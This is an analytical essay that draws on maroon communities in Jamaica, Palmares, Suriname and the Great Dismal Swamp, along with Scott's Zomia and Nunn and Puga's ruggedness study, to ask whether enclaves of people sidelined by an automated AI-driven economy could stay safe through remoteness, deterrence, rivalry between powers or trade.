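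The pattern fits the idea that cover mattered, but these colonies differed in other ways. Suriname was far larger than St Kitts, for example, so its maroons could also get much further from the nearest militia. Changes within a single island are better evidence. On Barbados, enslaved Africans and white servants hid in the woods and gullies during the early decades of the colony. Planters introduced sugar in the 1640s, and by the later seventeenth century it covered 70 per cent of the island. The militia could patrol the rest.

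St Thomas also became less safe for maroons after 1688. For a time they lived in caves and on cliffs that nobody could climb from the sea, but by the 1730s planters had cleared the natural forest and begun organising hunts. Runaways then built huts among the tall sugar canes, where they were fairly safe for the six months before the harvest. On St Croix, another Danish island, a peak called Maroon Mountain was no longer a safe retreat by the 1760s.

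Planters destroyed the refuge largely by clearing the forest for sugar, and did not have to become much better at searching it. More planters and militia also arrived with the sugar, so the loss of forest was not the only change.

Maroons needed more than good cover to survive. The three neighbouring Guianas had rivers running back into an enormous forest. In what became British Guiana, planters paid Amerindians 300 guilders for the right hand of every maroon they killed, and had brought maroon numbers down by the end of the eighteenth century. A similar tactic helped clear the maroons from Lead Mountain in French Guiana. But Suriname's maroons grew into large clans in much the same kind of forest. The bounty hunters presumably knew the forest about as well as the maroons did, which would have removed one of the main advantages of living there.

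### Hidden sites and lasting communities

Cuba's 62 recorded *palenques* were in the hills west of Havana, the highlands near Matanzas and the foothills of the Sierra Maestra. Hiding helped many of the sites last through the island's sugar boom despite expensive campaigns against them, and they eventually became small rural towns. Some are still called Palenque, but little else remains of the camps or the communities that lived in them.

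This may be partly because the habits that kept a camp hidden made it a poor place to raise a family. People kept their numbers small and built flimsy huts so they could abandon them. Newcomers usually could not leave the area for up to two years, in case they betrayed the camp.

A refuge could also be too remote for maroons to get gunpowder, metal tools or recruits. This may be why most maroon settlements in French Saint-Domingue lay between the cultivated plains and the mountains. In Suriname, a group that formed after 1750 stayed near the coast, much closer to the plantations than the older clans were. An enclave of sidelined humans could start with families, so it would not need recruits. It would still need medicines and tools, and a site hidden well enough to escape notice might be too isolated for residents to get them.

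### Strength and distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed that any state is strongest at home and weakens with distance, which would explain why remote places are safer. He called this effect the loss-of-strength gradient and summarized it as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*).

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the decline is steady. A colony has strength $M$ at home and loses $a$ for each kilometre, while a maroon community has strength $m$ on its own land. The community is the stronger of the two there if

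$$m > M - ad, \quad\text{or}\quad d > \frac{M-m}{a},$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. If $M=100$, $m=10$ and $a=2$, the community needs to be more than 45 kilometres away. Rougher country raises $a$, so if $a=3$, then 30 kilometres is enough. A good road might lower $a$ to 0.5, and the safe distance would then be 180 kilometres. Nowhere in Jamaica is that far from the coast. Some later treaties required maroons to help build roads, which in this model would have moved the colony closer to them.

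Pickering tested the link between distance and war using maps of every state's borders for each year from 1946 to 2010. One test covered more than 550,000 cases, each a pair of states in a given year, and the two states were at war in only 294 of them. Pickering measured distance in ten ways, such as from capital to capital or between the nearest borders, and concluded that it still matters. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so a link between closeness and war is only weak evidence that armies lose strength as they travel.

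Buhaug (2010) explains in *Dude, Where's My Conflict* that, under this theory, battles should happen where the two sides are roughly equal in strength. A defender should give in without a fight if the attacker is much stronger even after travelling. An enclave could therefore be at peace because it is out of reach, or because resistance is hopeless and it has already accepted whatever terms it was offered.

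Studies of civil wars support the importance of distance more clearly than that of rough terrain. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* reports that wars last substantially longer when they are far from the government's main stronghold or along remote international borders. That fits Le Maniel, whose people escaped French troops by crossing into Spanish territory. In *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001*, however, conflicts over territory were more likely far from the capital but in places without much rough terrain. This result doesn't refute the maroon evidence, because it concerns where rebellions break out rather than how long refuges last, but it is a reason not to assume that all mountains protect the communities in them.

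### Southeast Asia's hills

In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James C. Scott (2009) applied a similar idea to "Zomia", the uplands that run from central Vietnam to north-eastern India. The region is much larger than the Caribbean, covering 2.5 million square kilometres, and has about 100 million people. Scott argues that its inhabitants should be understood as "runaway, fugitive, maroon communities" whose ancestors fled slavery, taxes, conscription and war over some two thousand years. The valley kingdoms regarded them as primitive people whom civilisation had not yet reached.

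Scott calls the difficulty of extending a state's power over rough ground the "friction of terrain". Food was a large part of it. By Scott's estimate, a team of oxen eats as much grain as its cart holds in less than 250 kilometres, even on flat land. If the oxen ate the load steadily over the full 250 kilometres, five cartloads would have to set out for one to reach a place 200 kilometres away. Armies and tax collectors faced the same problem, and hills made it worse.

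Scott also argues that hill peoples' way of life, including their scattered villages and choice of crops, served partly to keep the state away. Cuban maroons, for example, grew root crops such as manioc and malanga. Officials could burn a field of ripe grain, but roots are much harder to destroy.

Scott calls the thesis controversial and the written record before 1500 somewhat speculative, so it is hard to know how many hill people descended from runaways. How these refuges ended matters more for sidelined humans. Scott thinks the argument makes little sense after 1945, because railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters made terrain much less of an obstacle. States have since moved loyal lowland settlers into the hills.

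Boulding argued similarly in the 1960s that cheaper transport and longer-range weapons had made distance less important. Defenders of the older theory reply that armies still need bases near the fighting, and that a rival's improvements can cancel out one's own. This reply is somewhat persuasive for great powers, but less so for a small enclave, which would be unlikely to keep pace with its neighbour's technology.

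It is hard to tell how much of the change in the hills was due to transport because, according to Scott, states also came to want the region's natural resources.

### Rugged land and the African slave trades

The best statistical evidence that rough ground protected people comes from Africa. Between 1400 and 1900, slave traders forced more than 18 million people out of their homelands, many of them captured in raids. In *Ruggedness*, Nunn and Puga (2012) asked whether caves, cliffs and steep hills had helped people escape.

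They measured how uneven the land was by taking points on a grid, roughly a kilometre apart, and comparing the height of each with its eight neighbours:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{8}(e_k-e_0)^2}.$$

Here $e_0$ is the elevation of the point and $e_k$ is that of each neighbour. The national average of the index, in hundreds of metres, is 0.04 for the Netherlands and 6.2 for Lesotho.

Nunn and Puga then compared ruggedness with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each of 49 African countries, relative to its area. Ruggedness alone accounted for almost 30 per cent of the variation. After allowing for soil, climate, diamonds and distance from the coast, one standard deviation more ruggedness went with slave exports 0.54 of a standard deviation lower. Because the export scale is logarithmic, that means about four-fifths fewer people taken for a country at the average on the scale.

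One objection is that fewer people may have lived in rugged areas to begin with. When Nunn and Puga controlled for estimated population density in 1400 and distances to the slave markets, the effect shrank by about a quarter but remained clear.

Nunn and Puga also compared incomes in 170 countries in 2000. Rugged countries were generally poorer, because steep land is expensive to farm, build on and cross. In Africa, rugged countries tended to be richer, and this difference disappeared once Nunn and Puga accounted for slave exports. The difference was largest in West Africa, where the slave trades did the most damage, and absent in North Africa, where there was little slave raiding.

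This evidence is less vulnerable to survivorship bias than the maroon record, because the sample includes the places where raiders took the most people. But national averages cannot show why any one village escaped. The raiders also had to climb the hills themselves, and an attacker with drones would not have to.

### Finding people from the air

Satellites make it much easier to find a settlement. *Monitoring forests from space* (2026), from the UN's food agency, describes how they can help protect forests, but the same images could reveal a new field or village. Private companies now collect a great deal of this imagery. In *The future of Earth observation*, David (2026) describes AI as helping researchers interpret it, so the number of people available to examine images may no longer limit the search much.

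People under trees are harder to see than fields, but ordinary cameras can now find them fairly often. In *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging*, Sheffer, Pinchover and colleagues (2026) used many overlapping drone photographs taken above a forest. Ground hidden by leaves in one photograph may be visible through a gap in another. A neural network combined the photographs into a three-dimensional model, and the researchers then removed the canopy from the model to show the forest floor.

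They scored 80.5 per cent at detecting people, on a measure that rewards finding them and penalises false alarms. A method using thermal cameras scored 92.2 per cent. Each scene took less than 25 minutes to process on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. Several of the researchers work for Rafael, an Israeli arms company, though the paper presents the method mainly as a tool for search and rescue and for surveying forests.

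The method was weaker in dense broadleaf forest and in direct sunlight, and one of the twelve flights was probably too dark to use. It also works best when each pixel covers only a centimetre or two of ground, so a drone would have to fly low and search a large forest patch by patch. Someone trying to avoid detection could also be harder to find than a lost hiker.

Jain and Kothari (2026), in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, had less success. They placed a bright white panel behind about 30 centimetres of vegetation and scanned it with a laser for nine minutes. The scan recorded 29 million points, but the panel did not stand out among them. A scan from above through tree canopy was no better. They got clearer views by combining pictures from many angles, but only in a simulated forest without wind or imperfect camera positions.

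Lasers are better at mapping the ground than at picking out people. idw's *The Local Costs of Remote Sensing* (2026) pictures a drone with a laser scanner that can map forest floors with high precision. Ground mapping matters more for an enclave than for a lone fugitive, because a community needs fields, houses and paths, which leave marks. Sheffer and colleagues note that their images can include trails and man-made objects as well as people.

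A person might still hide in thick forest today, but a village with farmland probably could not hide for long from anyone who looked carefully. It would also be unwise to rely on the remaining limits of detection in the long term. Jain and Kothari took some of their thermal pictures with a smartphone, and an automated economy could use far better equipment.

### Could any place be too costly for machines?

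After finding an enclave, machines would still have to enter it and, if their owners wanted the land, stay there. They would not need food or sleep, and they would not desert because conditions were bad. But they would face a version of Scott's ox problem, since a drone has to carry its battery and every extra sensor uses power. Charging stations along the way would solve much of this, as forward bases do for an army.

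It is harder to predict how cheaply robots could patrol steep or swampy ground, but they might not have to if the land were cleared. Once the planters of Barbados had cut down most of the island's woods, they did not need to hold them against runaways.

An ideal refuge would be hard for machines to operate in but comfortable enough for people. Deserts and polar regions are poor refuges because machines can withstand them better than people can. Wet tropical forest seems more promising. Damp and mud damage equipment, which then needs spare parts, and solar panels work badly in deep shade. People can grow food there, and their injuries can heal. But they need clearings to grow most of that food, and clearings also let in sunlight for solar panels and give drones somewhere to land.

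The sea is another possible refuge. Scott compares the sea nomads of Southeast Asia, who could raid and then disappear among the islands, to the hill peoples. But a boat has no trees to hide it from above, and a floating community would depend heavily on supplies from land. No obvious place passes the test, and any that did would have to keep passing it for generations as the machines improved.

A place can also be safe because nobody thinks it is worth taking. Such places are often hard to reach as well, since steep or swampy land is usually poor. In the model, a harmless enclave is safe when $L \le C/p$, where $L$ is the value of its land, $C$ is the cost of an attack and $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds. When an attack costs 50 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, the land can be worth as much as 167. When an attack costs 5 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the limit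 falls to about 5. If machines cut the cost to 1 and made success almost certain, only land worth about 1 or less would be safe. Better technology would not by itself make the land more valuable, but a much smaller rise in its value would be enough to put the enclave at risk.

Puerto Rico was a refuge for runaways from the Danish islands, although they could reach it in small boats. They were safer there partly because Danish militias could not follow them into Spanish territory, and partly because the island had few plantations and kept much of its original forest until the early nineteenth century.

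Dominica was less attractive to planters before Britain took it from France in 1763. Within ten years the new owners had switched from coffee and spices to sugar, and the number of enslaved people had risen from 5,872 to 15,753. Few colonists had previously wanted the mountains where the island's maroons lived, but by the mid-1780s the maroons were openly raiding plantations and the British were trying to remove them.

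## Armed resistance and deterrence

Most maroons who won terms from a colonial government had fought it first. Their fighting could deter attacks by making the government expect to lose more than it would gain. In Jamaica, the colonists fought for about a decade before deciding that their losses were too high.

### The First Maroon War

The war ran from about 1728 until 1739 in the west of Jamaica and 1740 in the east. According to a Penn Museum article, the island then had about 8,000 white colonists, 80,000 slaves, and roughly a thousand maroons in the interior. Some writers of the time estimated that there were several thousand maroons.

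The colony could turn very few of its people into soldiers. Only about 1,000 colonists were heads of families or owned property, and they were needed at home to guard their slaves. The white militia came mostly from the island's 1,500 indentured servants, who had little reason to die for their masters' land. Armed Black men, free or enslaved, made up more than half of most expeditions. Maroons hidden near the line of march called out to them, asked after their wives and invited them to desert, and some did.

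Governor Edward Trelawny wrote in 1738 that "the greatest difficulty is not to beat, but to see the enemy." Even the best woodsmen covered no more than five miles a day in maroon country. One expedition in 1730 got lost, and about a quarter of its men drowned or died of sickness without meeting a maroon. Regular troops from Britain did no better, because malaria and yellow fever killed so many of them.

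Soldiers usually met maroons in an ambush. The only way up to the village of Quao, an eastern leader, was a narrow path lined with pits about four feet deep, where defenders rested their guns on forked sticks. Lookouts gave them five or six hours' warning. Fear of such places also helped protect the maroons. Once, 200 sailors and about 100 soldiers turned back at the first shout of an ambush, threw away their food and medicines, drank the rum and marched home.

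Maroons were also prepared to lose a village. A captive described the plan for defending Nanny Town, the main eastern settlement. Three groups of 100 men would surround the attackers at the beat of a drum, but if the attackers were too strong, the women would burn the houses.

Colonists took Nanny Town more than once. Colonel George Brooks reported one capture in December 1734, in letters that British History Online reproduces. Brooks called the place only "the Negro Town", but the date and the officers involved point to Nanny Town. The attackers spent a night in the rain without a fire, and three of them were wounded. The maroons burned most of the houses and kept shooting from the hills. Brooks soon had almost nothing to feed the men, and so many had deserted that only about 300 armed men remained. Brooks warned that they would leave too unless help came quickly.

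The maroons' losses at Nanny Town are disputed. Sivapragasam (2018), in *After the Treaties*, notes that most historians accept an eighteenth-century claim that the militia killed hundreds when it captured the town. But a Captain Dwarris told the colony's assembly in 1736 that he had taken six prisoners there and shot two others, whose bodies a river carried away. Another officer, Brooks, reported that his men found several bodies. Maroon oral historians also remember few deaths. The officers' accounts may describe different attacks, but neither supports a figure in the hundreds. The National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* notes that losing the town was a blow to the eastern maroons but did not defeat them.

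### What the war cost the colony

Some estimates from the time put the cost of the war at more than £200,000, according to Sivapragasam. Derek Bishton's *01 March 1738*, a page on a personal website, gives more than £100,000 for 1730–34 alone. The figures cover different periods, so they may well be compatible. If the higher one is roughly right, the colony spent about £200 for each of the thousand or so maroons who came under the treaties, far more than it could have recovered by re-enslaving them.

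The colony also lost the use of land it had hoped to farm, especially in the fertile northern districts. Between 1696 and 1734 the assembly passed 44 laws to deal with the maroons, with little effect.

Planters were at least as worried about the people they still held as slaves. John Smith, a planter whose account appears in British History Online's *America and West Indies* (1953), reported that many slaves on the north side were doing less than half their former work. Their owners did not dare punish them in case they joined the rebels. Merchants trading with Jamaica told London in February 1734 that a fourth attempt to defeat the maroons had failed and that the rebels might soon outnumber the white inhabitants. The warning about numbers was greatly exaggerated if there were about eight colonists for every maroon. Many colonists also suspected that the Spanish in Cuba were helping the maroons,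 and feared an open alliance.

These letters were appeals for troops, and ministers in London discounted them. Newton (1953) explains in *Introduction*, a survey of the colonial papers for 1734–35, that ministers remembered how badly Jamaica had treated the regiments already sent. They sent more soldiers anyway because the island was too valuable to lose. The maroons were not responsible for all of Jamaica's difficulties, many of which the assembly blamed on long droughts and three hurricanes within fourteen years.

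### Why the government sought peace

Historians differ over which side was winning when the western maroons made peace in 1739. The Penn Museum article emphasises that Colonel John Guthrie had just captured the town of the western leader, Cudjoe, and used this to press for terms. Sivapragasam emphasises that the colony made the first offer. The governor's council told Guthrie to seek certain concessions but, if he couldn't get them, to sign on the best terms available. Governor Trelawny later claimed that the maroons had asked for peace first.

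Both sides were probably close to exhaustion. Decades later, Cudjoe told the planter Edward Long that the western maroons had been surrounded and starving, with their crops destroyed. According to maroon tradition, people ate their food raw so that smoke would not give them away. The colonists did not know how desperate the maroons were.

Peace therefore depended partly on officials not knowing about the famine. If they had known, they might have kept Guthrie's men in the field for a few more months. Aerial surveillance would make it much harder for an enclave to hide such a weakness.

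### Palmares

Palmares fought for far longer than Jamaica's maroons but lost. By 1602, Portuguese settlers were complaining about runaways in the hills behind Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil. After the Dutch invaded the colony in 1630, thousands of enslaved people used the war to escape to those hills. In 1645, a Dutch expedition entered one large settlement after its inhabitants had left and found 220 buildings, a church, four forges and a council house.

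The Portuguese drove out the Dutch in 1654 and could then concentrate on Palmares. By the 1670s a king, Ganga Zumba, ruled nine main settlements and many smaller ones. His people bought guns from Portuguese neighbours and let some of them graze cattle on Palmares land. In 1676–77 Captain Fernão Carrilho led an attack that wounded the king and captured some of his children and grandchildren. Ganga Zumba then asked for peace.

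In 1678, the governor of Pernambuco agreed to pardon King Ganga Zumba and his followers and to let people born in Palmares keep their freedom. In return, they had to move closer to the Portuguese settlements and hand back everyone born elsewhere, including those who had escaped to join them. Zumbi, one of the king's most powerful commanders, refused the terms and led a revolt. Ganga Zumba died soon afterwards, apparently of poison, though nobody has proved who was responsible. Planters then broke the agreement and re-enslaved many of the people who had moved.

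Zumbi's forces held off six Portuguese expeditions between 1680 and 1686. The government then brought in Domingos Jorge Velho, a commander from São Paulo known for fighting Indigenous peoples. With a second commander, local troops and many Indigenous allies, Velho attacked the main fortress, Macaco, which fell in January 1694. According to some accounts, 200 people killed themselves rather than return to slavery. Zumbi escaped wounded, but someone betrayed him, and the Portuguese beheaded him in November 1695.

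The government gave Velho and his followers land in the conquered territory so that they would stay and keep Palmares from re-forming. This may help explain why Velho succeeded where others had failed. The men who took Nanny Town with Brooks, by contrast, wanted to get back to their families and farms. Smaller groups of runaways survived in the region around Palmares, but they never rebuilt the kingdom.

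### Informers and bounty hunters

A colonial government could also pay people who already knew the country. Dominica's maroons were reputed to be the most organised and disciplined after Jamaica's, and the British tried to negotiate with them before using force. deGroot and colleagues give an estimate of 300 people for their settlement in 1785, but 559 surrendered in 1814, so either the estimate was low or many others had joined by then.

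The captives who revealed Dominica's hideouts had a strong reason to talk, because each could gain freedom while the rest of the community bore the loss. Jamaica used the same incentive. The act confirming Cudjoe's treaty, transcribed in A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*, also freed five Black guides who had led expeditions.

Planters in what became British Guiana offered bounties to Indigenous hunters who found maroons in the forest. Paying only for results was probably much cheaper than sending soldiers who might never find anyone.

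### Why some fighters won terms

The losses that maroons inflicted clearly mattered, but they do not explain these outcomes by themselves. Palmares resisted for most of a century and defeated more expeditions than many communities faced. Its size may even have been a disadvantage, because the Portuguese could besiege its fortified capital, while Jamaica's maroons could burn their own villages and start again elsewhere.

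Secrecy also protected communities, which became easier to attack when captives or hired hunters gave colonial troops the knowledge they lacked. It could hide a community's hunger and low numbers, as it did for Cudjoe.

The role of unity is harder to judge. Jamaica's eastern and western maroons were not a single force, and Cudjoe once turned away a party from the east for lack of food. But Sivapragasam found a report from the peace talks that a captain of the eastern maroons had joined Cudjoe with 100 armed men. A community seems to have needed a leader who could make an agreement and get followers to accept it. Cudjoe had that authority in the west, while Ganga Zumba could not get Zumbi to accept his agreement. Cudjoe also had much better terms to offer, since his treaty let recent runaways stay.

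### Playing one empire against another

Some maroons survived partly because the power they fought had rivals. The maroons of Le Maniel, on the border of French and Spanish Hispaniola, agreed in the 1780s to settle on French territory, but backed out in February 1786. DeGroot and colleagues report that the French suspected Spanish traders, who bought the maroons' goods for almost nothing, of advising them to refuse. The maroons' raids stopped, but French settlers still kept away.

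In Belize, where British settlers used enslaved people to cut timber, the Spanish commander across the border offered runaways freedom and protection. This hurt the British and required little of Spain. It also gave the runaways a refuge they did not have to defend on their own.

But an ally's interests could change. The Caribs, the Indigenous people of St Vincent, at first returned runaways to slavery, but began to welcome them in the later seventeenth century, when they realised that Europeans wanted the island. So many runaways came that they soon outnumbered the Caribs, who then invited the British and French to remove them. The maroons fought off a French invasion in 1719 and held out for several more decades.

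In the case of Palmares, the Dutch and the Portuguese both wanted sugar plantations. Their war helped people escape, but once the Dutch controlled the plantations, they too sent expeditions against Palmares. A rival empire was useful to maroons only if it had something to gain from their survival, or at least from the trouble they caused its enemy.

### What sidelined humans could threaten

People can put pressure on a stronger power by damaging what it has or withholding something it needs. Jamaica's maroons did both by burning estates and, through their example, making enslaved people less willing to work. A few hundred fighters could therefore disrupt the labour of many thousands. An enclave could not use its example to disrupt the work of machines in this way unless some of them took its side.

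The leverage workers gain by withholding labour depends on how expensive they are to replace. Suppose workers can stop production worth 100 a year, and using machines instead would cost an extra 80 a year. The owners might concede up to 80 to keep the workers. If the extra cost falls to 5, the workers can demand at most 5, even if they still do all the work. Workers can therefore lose their leverage well before machines replace them. Refusing to serve in an army similarly matters less once machines can take the soldiers' places.

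This decline might not be smooth. When machines do nearly everything, the few people doing the remaining essential work could halt the whole economy, so their leverage might even rise for a while. But the owners could afford to pay such a small group very well, and the group would have little reason to bargain for everyone else. It would also lose its leverage once machines could do those last tasks.

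People can do damage even when nobody needs their work. Mohseni expects this form of leverage to weaken too as the economy grows. That is a serious problem for people who want a large share of what machines produce, but less so for an enclave that only wants to keep a poor valley. If the economy would lose 10 by attacking a valley worth 5, the attack is a bad bargain whether the economy's output is 100 or 100,000. The protection would fail if growth raised the valley's value above 10. French strategists made a similar case for their nuclear force during the Cold War. The French force could not match the Soviet Union's, but it only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth.

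This argument works best for damage that the enclave would do only in response to an attack. In the model, threatening such damage raises the cost of attacking, $C$. Constant raiding instead raises the harm of leaving the enclave alone, $H$, which gives the stronger side another reason to attack. Maroons could not easily separate the two, because colonists learned what maroons could do from their raids and ambushes, and because maroons needed to raid for supplies.

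### Weapons that maroons never had

No maroon community could threaten Britain or Portugal itself. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and governments have large armies and legal authority over the land and electricity that machines use. As long as people still command these forces and institutions, humans would probably begin from a far stronger position than any maroons did and be able to inflict enormous losses on anyone who tried to push them aside.

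It is less clear that deterrence would benefit sidelined humans. An enclave would not control the missiles of the state around it, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might not use those missiles to defend the enclave. If a few owners of AI controlled the government, its weapons would protect the owners and deter the enclave from resisting them.

A slow loss of influence also gives a government no obvious moment to act. Deterrence is easiest when everyone can recognise the forbidden act, such as an invasion. No government would threaten nuclear war because workers' share of income had fallen by another percentage point, though many such changes could together leave people powerless. The threat would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy much of what people need to live.

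These weapons might not stay usable either. Machines could become better at finding them, shooting them down or disabling the systems that control them. But the defences would have to be extremely good, because even one nuclear weapon that got through could destroy a city or a great deal of industry. Nuclear deterrence might therefore survive a large technological gap. Maintenance could be a bigger weakness, since people would depend on the automated economy for parts and technical work. Jamaica's maroons had a similar problem with gunpowder. The Penn Museum article describes how they made two captive boys write passes in a planter's name, then used the passes to buy powder in Kingston, but an automated economy would probably check buyers more carefully.

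A threat can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose an enclave's land is worth 20 to an attacker who is sure to take it, the enclave's weapons could do damage worth 100, and the attacker's other losses would be 5. If a surprise attack had a 90 per cent chance of disabling the weapons, the attacker would expect to lose 15 (10 from the weapons and 5 from other losses) and gain 20. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 55, and the enclave would be safe. A deterrent therefore needs to survive a first strike, as a maroon band could by scattering into the hills.

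If AI is growing stronger, its owners can usually gain by waiting, while people may feel pressure to use their leverage before they lose it. But if the owners expect people to do so, they have a reason to strike first. An agreement could remove the danger of conflict only if both sides believed it would last after the balance of power changed.

### Could rivalry between AI blocs protect a weaker party?

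An automated economy might consist of rival blocs, each a group of states or companies with its own AI systems. A bloc could protect an enclave just to keep a rival from taking the land, even if the enclave produced nothing and had no army. Rivalry is therefore one of the few protections maroons had that might not depend much on demand for human labour.

The protection would work only if neither bloc could easily take the land without provoking the other. An enclave near a border might meet this condition, while one deep inside a bloc's territory probably would not. Spain could help the maroons of Le Maniel because they lived beside its colony, but it had no comparable way to shelter a community surrounded by French plantations.

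Rivalry could also make the blocs less tolerant of enclaves. Each might want every available source of energy to keep up, as both the Dutch and the Portuguese wanted Pernambuco's sugar. An enclave that accepted help from one bloc could become a target for the other. Even a successful buffer would have limited freedom, because its protector could threaten to withdraw its support.

Human states caught between stronger rivals have had mixed results. Siam, now Thailand, remained independent between British and French colonies, although it gave up territory to both. Poland's three powerful neighbours agreed to divide it, and by 1795 no Polish state remained. AI blocs could also divide an enclave, and they might reach an agreement more easily if their systems could check that each side was keeping to it.

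## Trade and economic usefulness

Hardly any maroon community could make everything it used, so even those at war with the planters kept buying from plantations, selling to them or robbing them. Much of the gunpowder that maroons fired at colonial troops came from the colonies. Trade gave some colonists a reason to want maroons nearby, but it also let more outsiders learn where the maroons lived.

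### What maroons bought and sold

Suriname's maroons were nearly self-sufficient. They grew their own food, built houses of timber and palm leaves, got oil from palm kernels and made salt from the ashes of palm trees. Manufactured goods were the exception, deGroot and colleagues note. As the maroons' numbers grew after 1750, they wanted more of the things that only plantations had, and their raids escalated into guerrilla warfare.

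In Cuba, people in the fortified camps sometimes sold surplus crops, but their most tradeable goods were wild honey and beeswax, which they exchanged for clothing, gunpowder, weapons and tools. They traded with pirates, white farmers and merchants, and also through Black go-betweens on nearby plantations. Bumba, the camp that Antonio de León found hard to approach, traded with Jamaica and Hispaniola through the operators of small boats. When a camp could not trade enough, its people raided.

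Some raids were a disguised form of supply. Enslaved people collected what the maroons needed and left it in a field or at an agreed spot, and the maroons staged a "raid" soon afterwards. Not everyone on the plantations helped willingly. Maroons also destroyed the gardens that enslaved people grew for themselves, and kidnapped women.

After the Suriname treaties of the 1760s, nervous colonists introduced passes that severely limited maroons' access to the plantation areas. Later, in the years before it abolished slavery in 1863, the government wanted more of their labour and tried to persuade them to give up their mix of small farming and occasional jobs for regular wage work. They could refuse partly because they lived so far away and partly because they could feed themselves from their own land.

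Two of the largest groups, the Saamaka and the Ndyuka, cut timber and floated it down to the coast. During the gold rush of the late nineteenth century, maroon boatmen carried miners and supplies upriver. They were valuable because few outsiders could navigate the rapids, which had earlier helped keep soldiers out.

### The Great Dismal Swamp

People in the interior of the Great Dismal Swamp seem to have traded much less. The archaeologist Daniel Sayers spent more than ten years excavating a 20-acre island there. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Deep in the Swamps, Archaeologists Are Finding How Fugitive Slaves Kept Their Freedom*, he recovered 3,604 objects, which would all fit in a shoebox.

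The only stone in the interior came from tools that Indigenous people had left behind. Maroons reshaped old arrowheads into small knives and scrapers and used them until almost nothing remained. The soil held so few manufactured objects that Sayers had to date some layers by measuring when the sand was last exposed to sunlight.

Lucas (2016) reviewed *A Desolate Place for a Defiant People*, Sayers's book about the swamp, and found its picture of a fairly equal, self-supplying community convincing but its evidence thin at times. Cloth, salt and food would have left little trace, so trade in them could have gone unnoticed. Sayers's team had also dug only about 1 per cent of the island. Their finds included gunflints, lead shot, glass and bits of clay pipe, so at least a few outside goods arrived.

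Companies began cutting canals into the swamp in the 1760s, and by the 1830s there were tens of miles of them. *The Great Dismal Swamp*, from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, describes boats carrying goods and people along the canals all year round. The companies used thousands of enslaved workers to dig the canals and to fell cedar and cypress, much of it for roof shingles.

Maroons found work in this business. The Suffolk News-Herald's *The swamp dwellers* explains that labourers received provisions and a quota of shingles, and their superiors did not particularly care how they met it. Researchers digging at a former labour camp think some of these labourers subcontracted part of the work to maroons. *City of Refuge* (Nevius, 2020) found that company slaves also traded goods and provisions with maroons, often with the tacit acceptance of white company agents. Some white landowners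 hired maroons directly.

Sayers found many more mass-produced goods at a canal workers' settlement from about 1820 to 1860 than on the island. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Maris-Wolf, 2012) argues that after about 1800 the swamp's maroons lived in "communities within communities". They worked for wages beside Black and white labourers, and their legal status as fugitives set them apart more than the surrounding wilderness did.

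Historians therefore describe the same swamp rather differently. Sayers describes permanent settlements that had removed themselves from the slave economy, while Nevius writes mainly about people who escaped for a time and stayed in contact with it. The difference probably comes partly from the evidence they used. *Marronage and the Great Dismal Swamp*, a review published by the African American Intellectual History Society (AAIHS), calls Nevius's book a top-down history that focuses heavily on the swamp companies. Company papers would mostly record the maroons who dealt with companies, whereas the island Sayers studied was far from the canals.

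### Whether trade protected maroons

The canals that brought paid work also gave slave-catchers a way into the swamp. Being useful to one white man gave a maroon little protection from others. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted reported in 1856 that poorer whites sometimes employed maroons, but when he asked whether local people ever shot them, he was told that they did.

Trade seems to have helped maroons most when the people they traded with had something to lose from an attack on the community. That was true of the Spanish merchants who sold goods for the maroons of Le Maniel, but not of French planters, who could get a maroon's labour by recapturing the person.

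The model of the stronger side's choice can include trade with one more quantity. Let $V$ be what trade with the enclave is worth to the stronger side, and suppose that a successful attack would end it. Leaving the enclave alone is then worth $V-H$, and the condition for safety becomes

$$C \ge p(L+H-V).$$

The harmless enclave that was easy to attack, with $L=40$, $p=0.95$ and $C=5$, is safe only if $V$ is at least about 35, so its trade has to be worth nearly as much as its land. Even this assumes that the people who profit from the trade can influence the decision to attack. If the profits go to a few merchants and a government wants the land, $V$ may count for much less.

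Trade was not essential everywhere. Sayers found evidence that a community thrived on the island up to the Civil War, although its people apparently had little contact with outsiders. Because of this isolation, they lacked most manufactured goods, and for much of the period they had nothing better than a reworked arrowhead for some jobs.

### Comparative advantage

Sidelined humans would have to trade with machines that were better than them at nearly everything. Both sides could still gain because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. The principle depends on opportunity cost, the amount of one good that a producer gives up to make another.

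Suppose a villager can grow 4 kilograms of grain in a day or make one tool, while a machine can grow 1,000 kilograms or make 1,000 tools. To make a tool, the villager gives up 4 kilograms of grain, but the machine's owner gives up only 1. If they trade at 2 kilograms for a tool, the villager saves 2 kilograms on each tool and the owner gains 1, even though the machine is far better at both jobs. Whenever opportunity costs differ, both sides can have more than they could produce alone by trading at some price between those costs.

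This result needs several assumptions:

- Each side can produce for itself if there is no deal.
- Neither side can take what it wants by force.
- Transport, bargaining and enforcement cost less than the gain from trade.
- Each side keeps its own land and equipment. If the villager is only a tenant, a landlord may prefer to rent the field to the machine's owner.

A worker with no land is in a very different position from the villager. Suppose a machine costs $0.50 an hour and does in one hour what takes a person ten. No employer will pay more than $0.05 for an hour of the person's work, so a ten-hour day earns at most $0.50. If food costs $2 a day, the worker is $1.50 short and will starve without some other income. The worker still gains from trade in Ricardo's sense, because $0.50 is more than nothing, but such a gain may not be enough to live on.

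The worker in this example could survive if an hour of machine time cost at least $2, which might happen if machines were scarce and in high demand. The worker could also survive if machines made food so cheaply that a day's supply cost $0.50 or less. Survival depends on the price of food relative to that of machine time. Food needs land and energy, which could become expensive as the automated economy grew.

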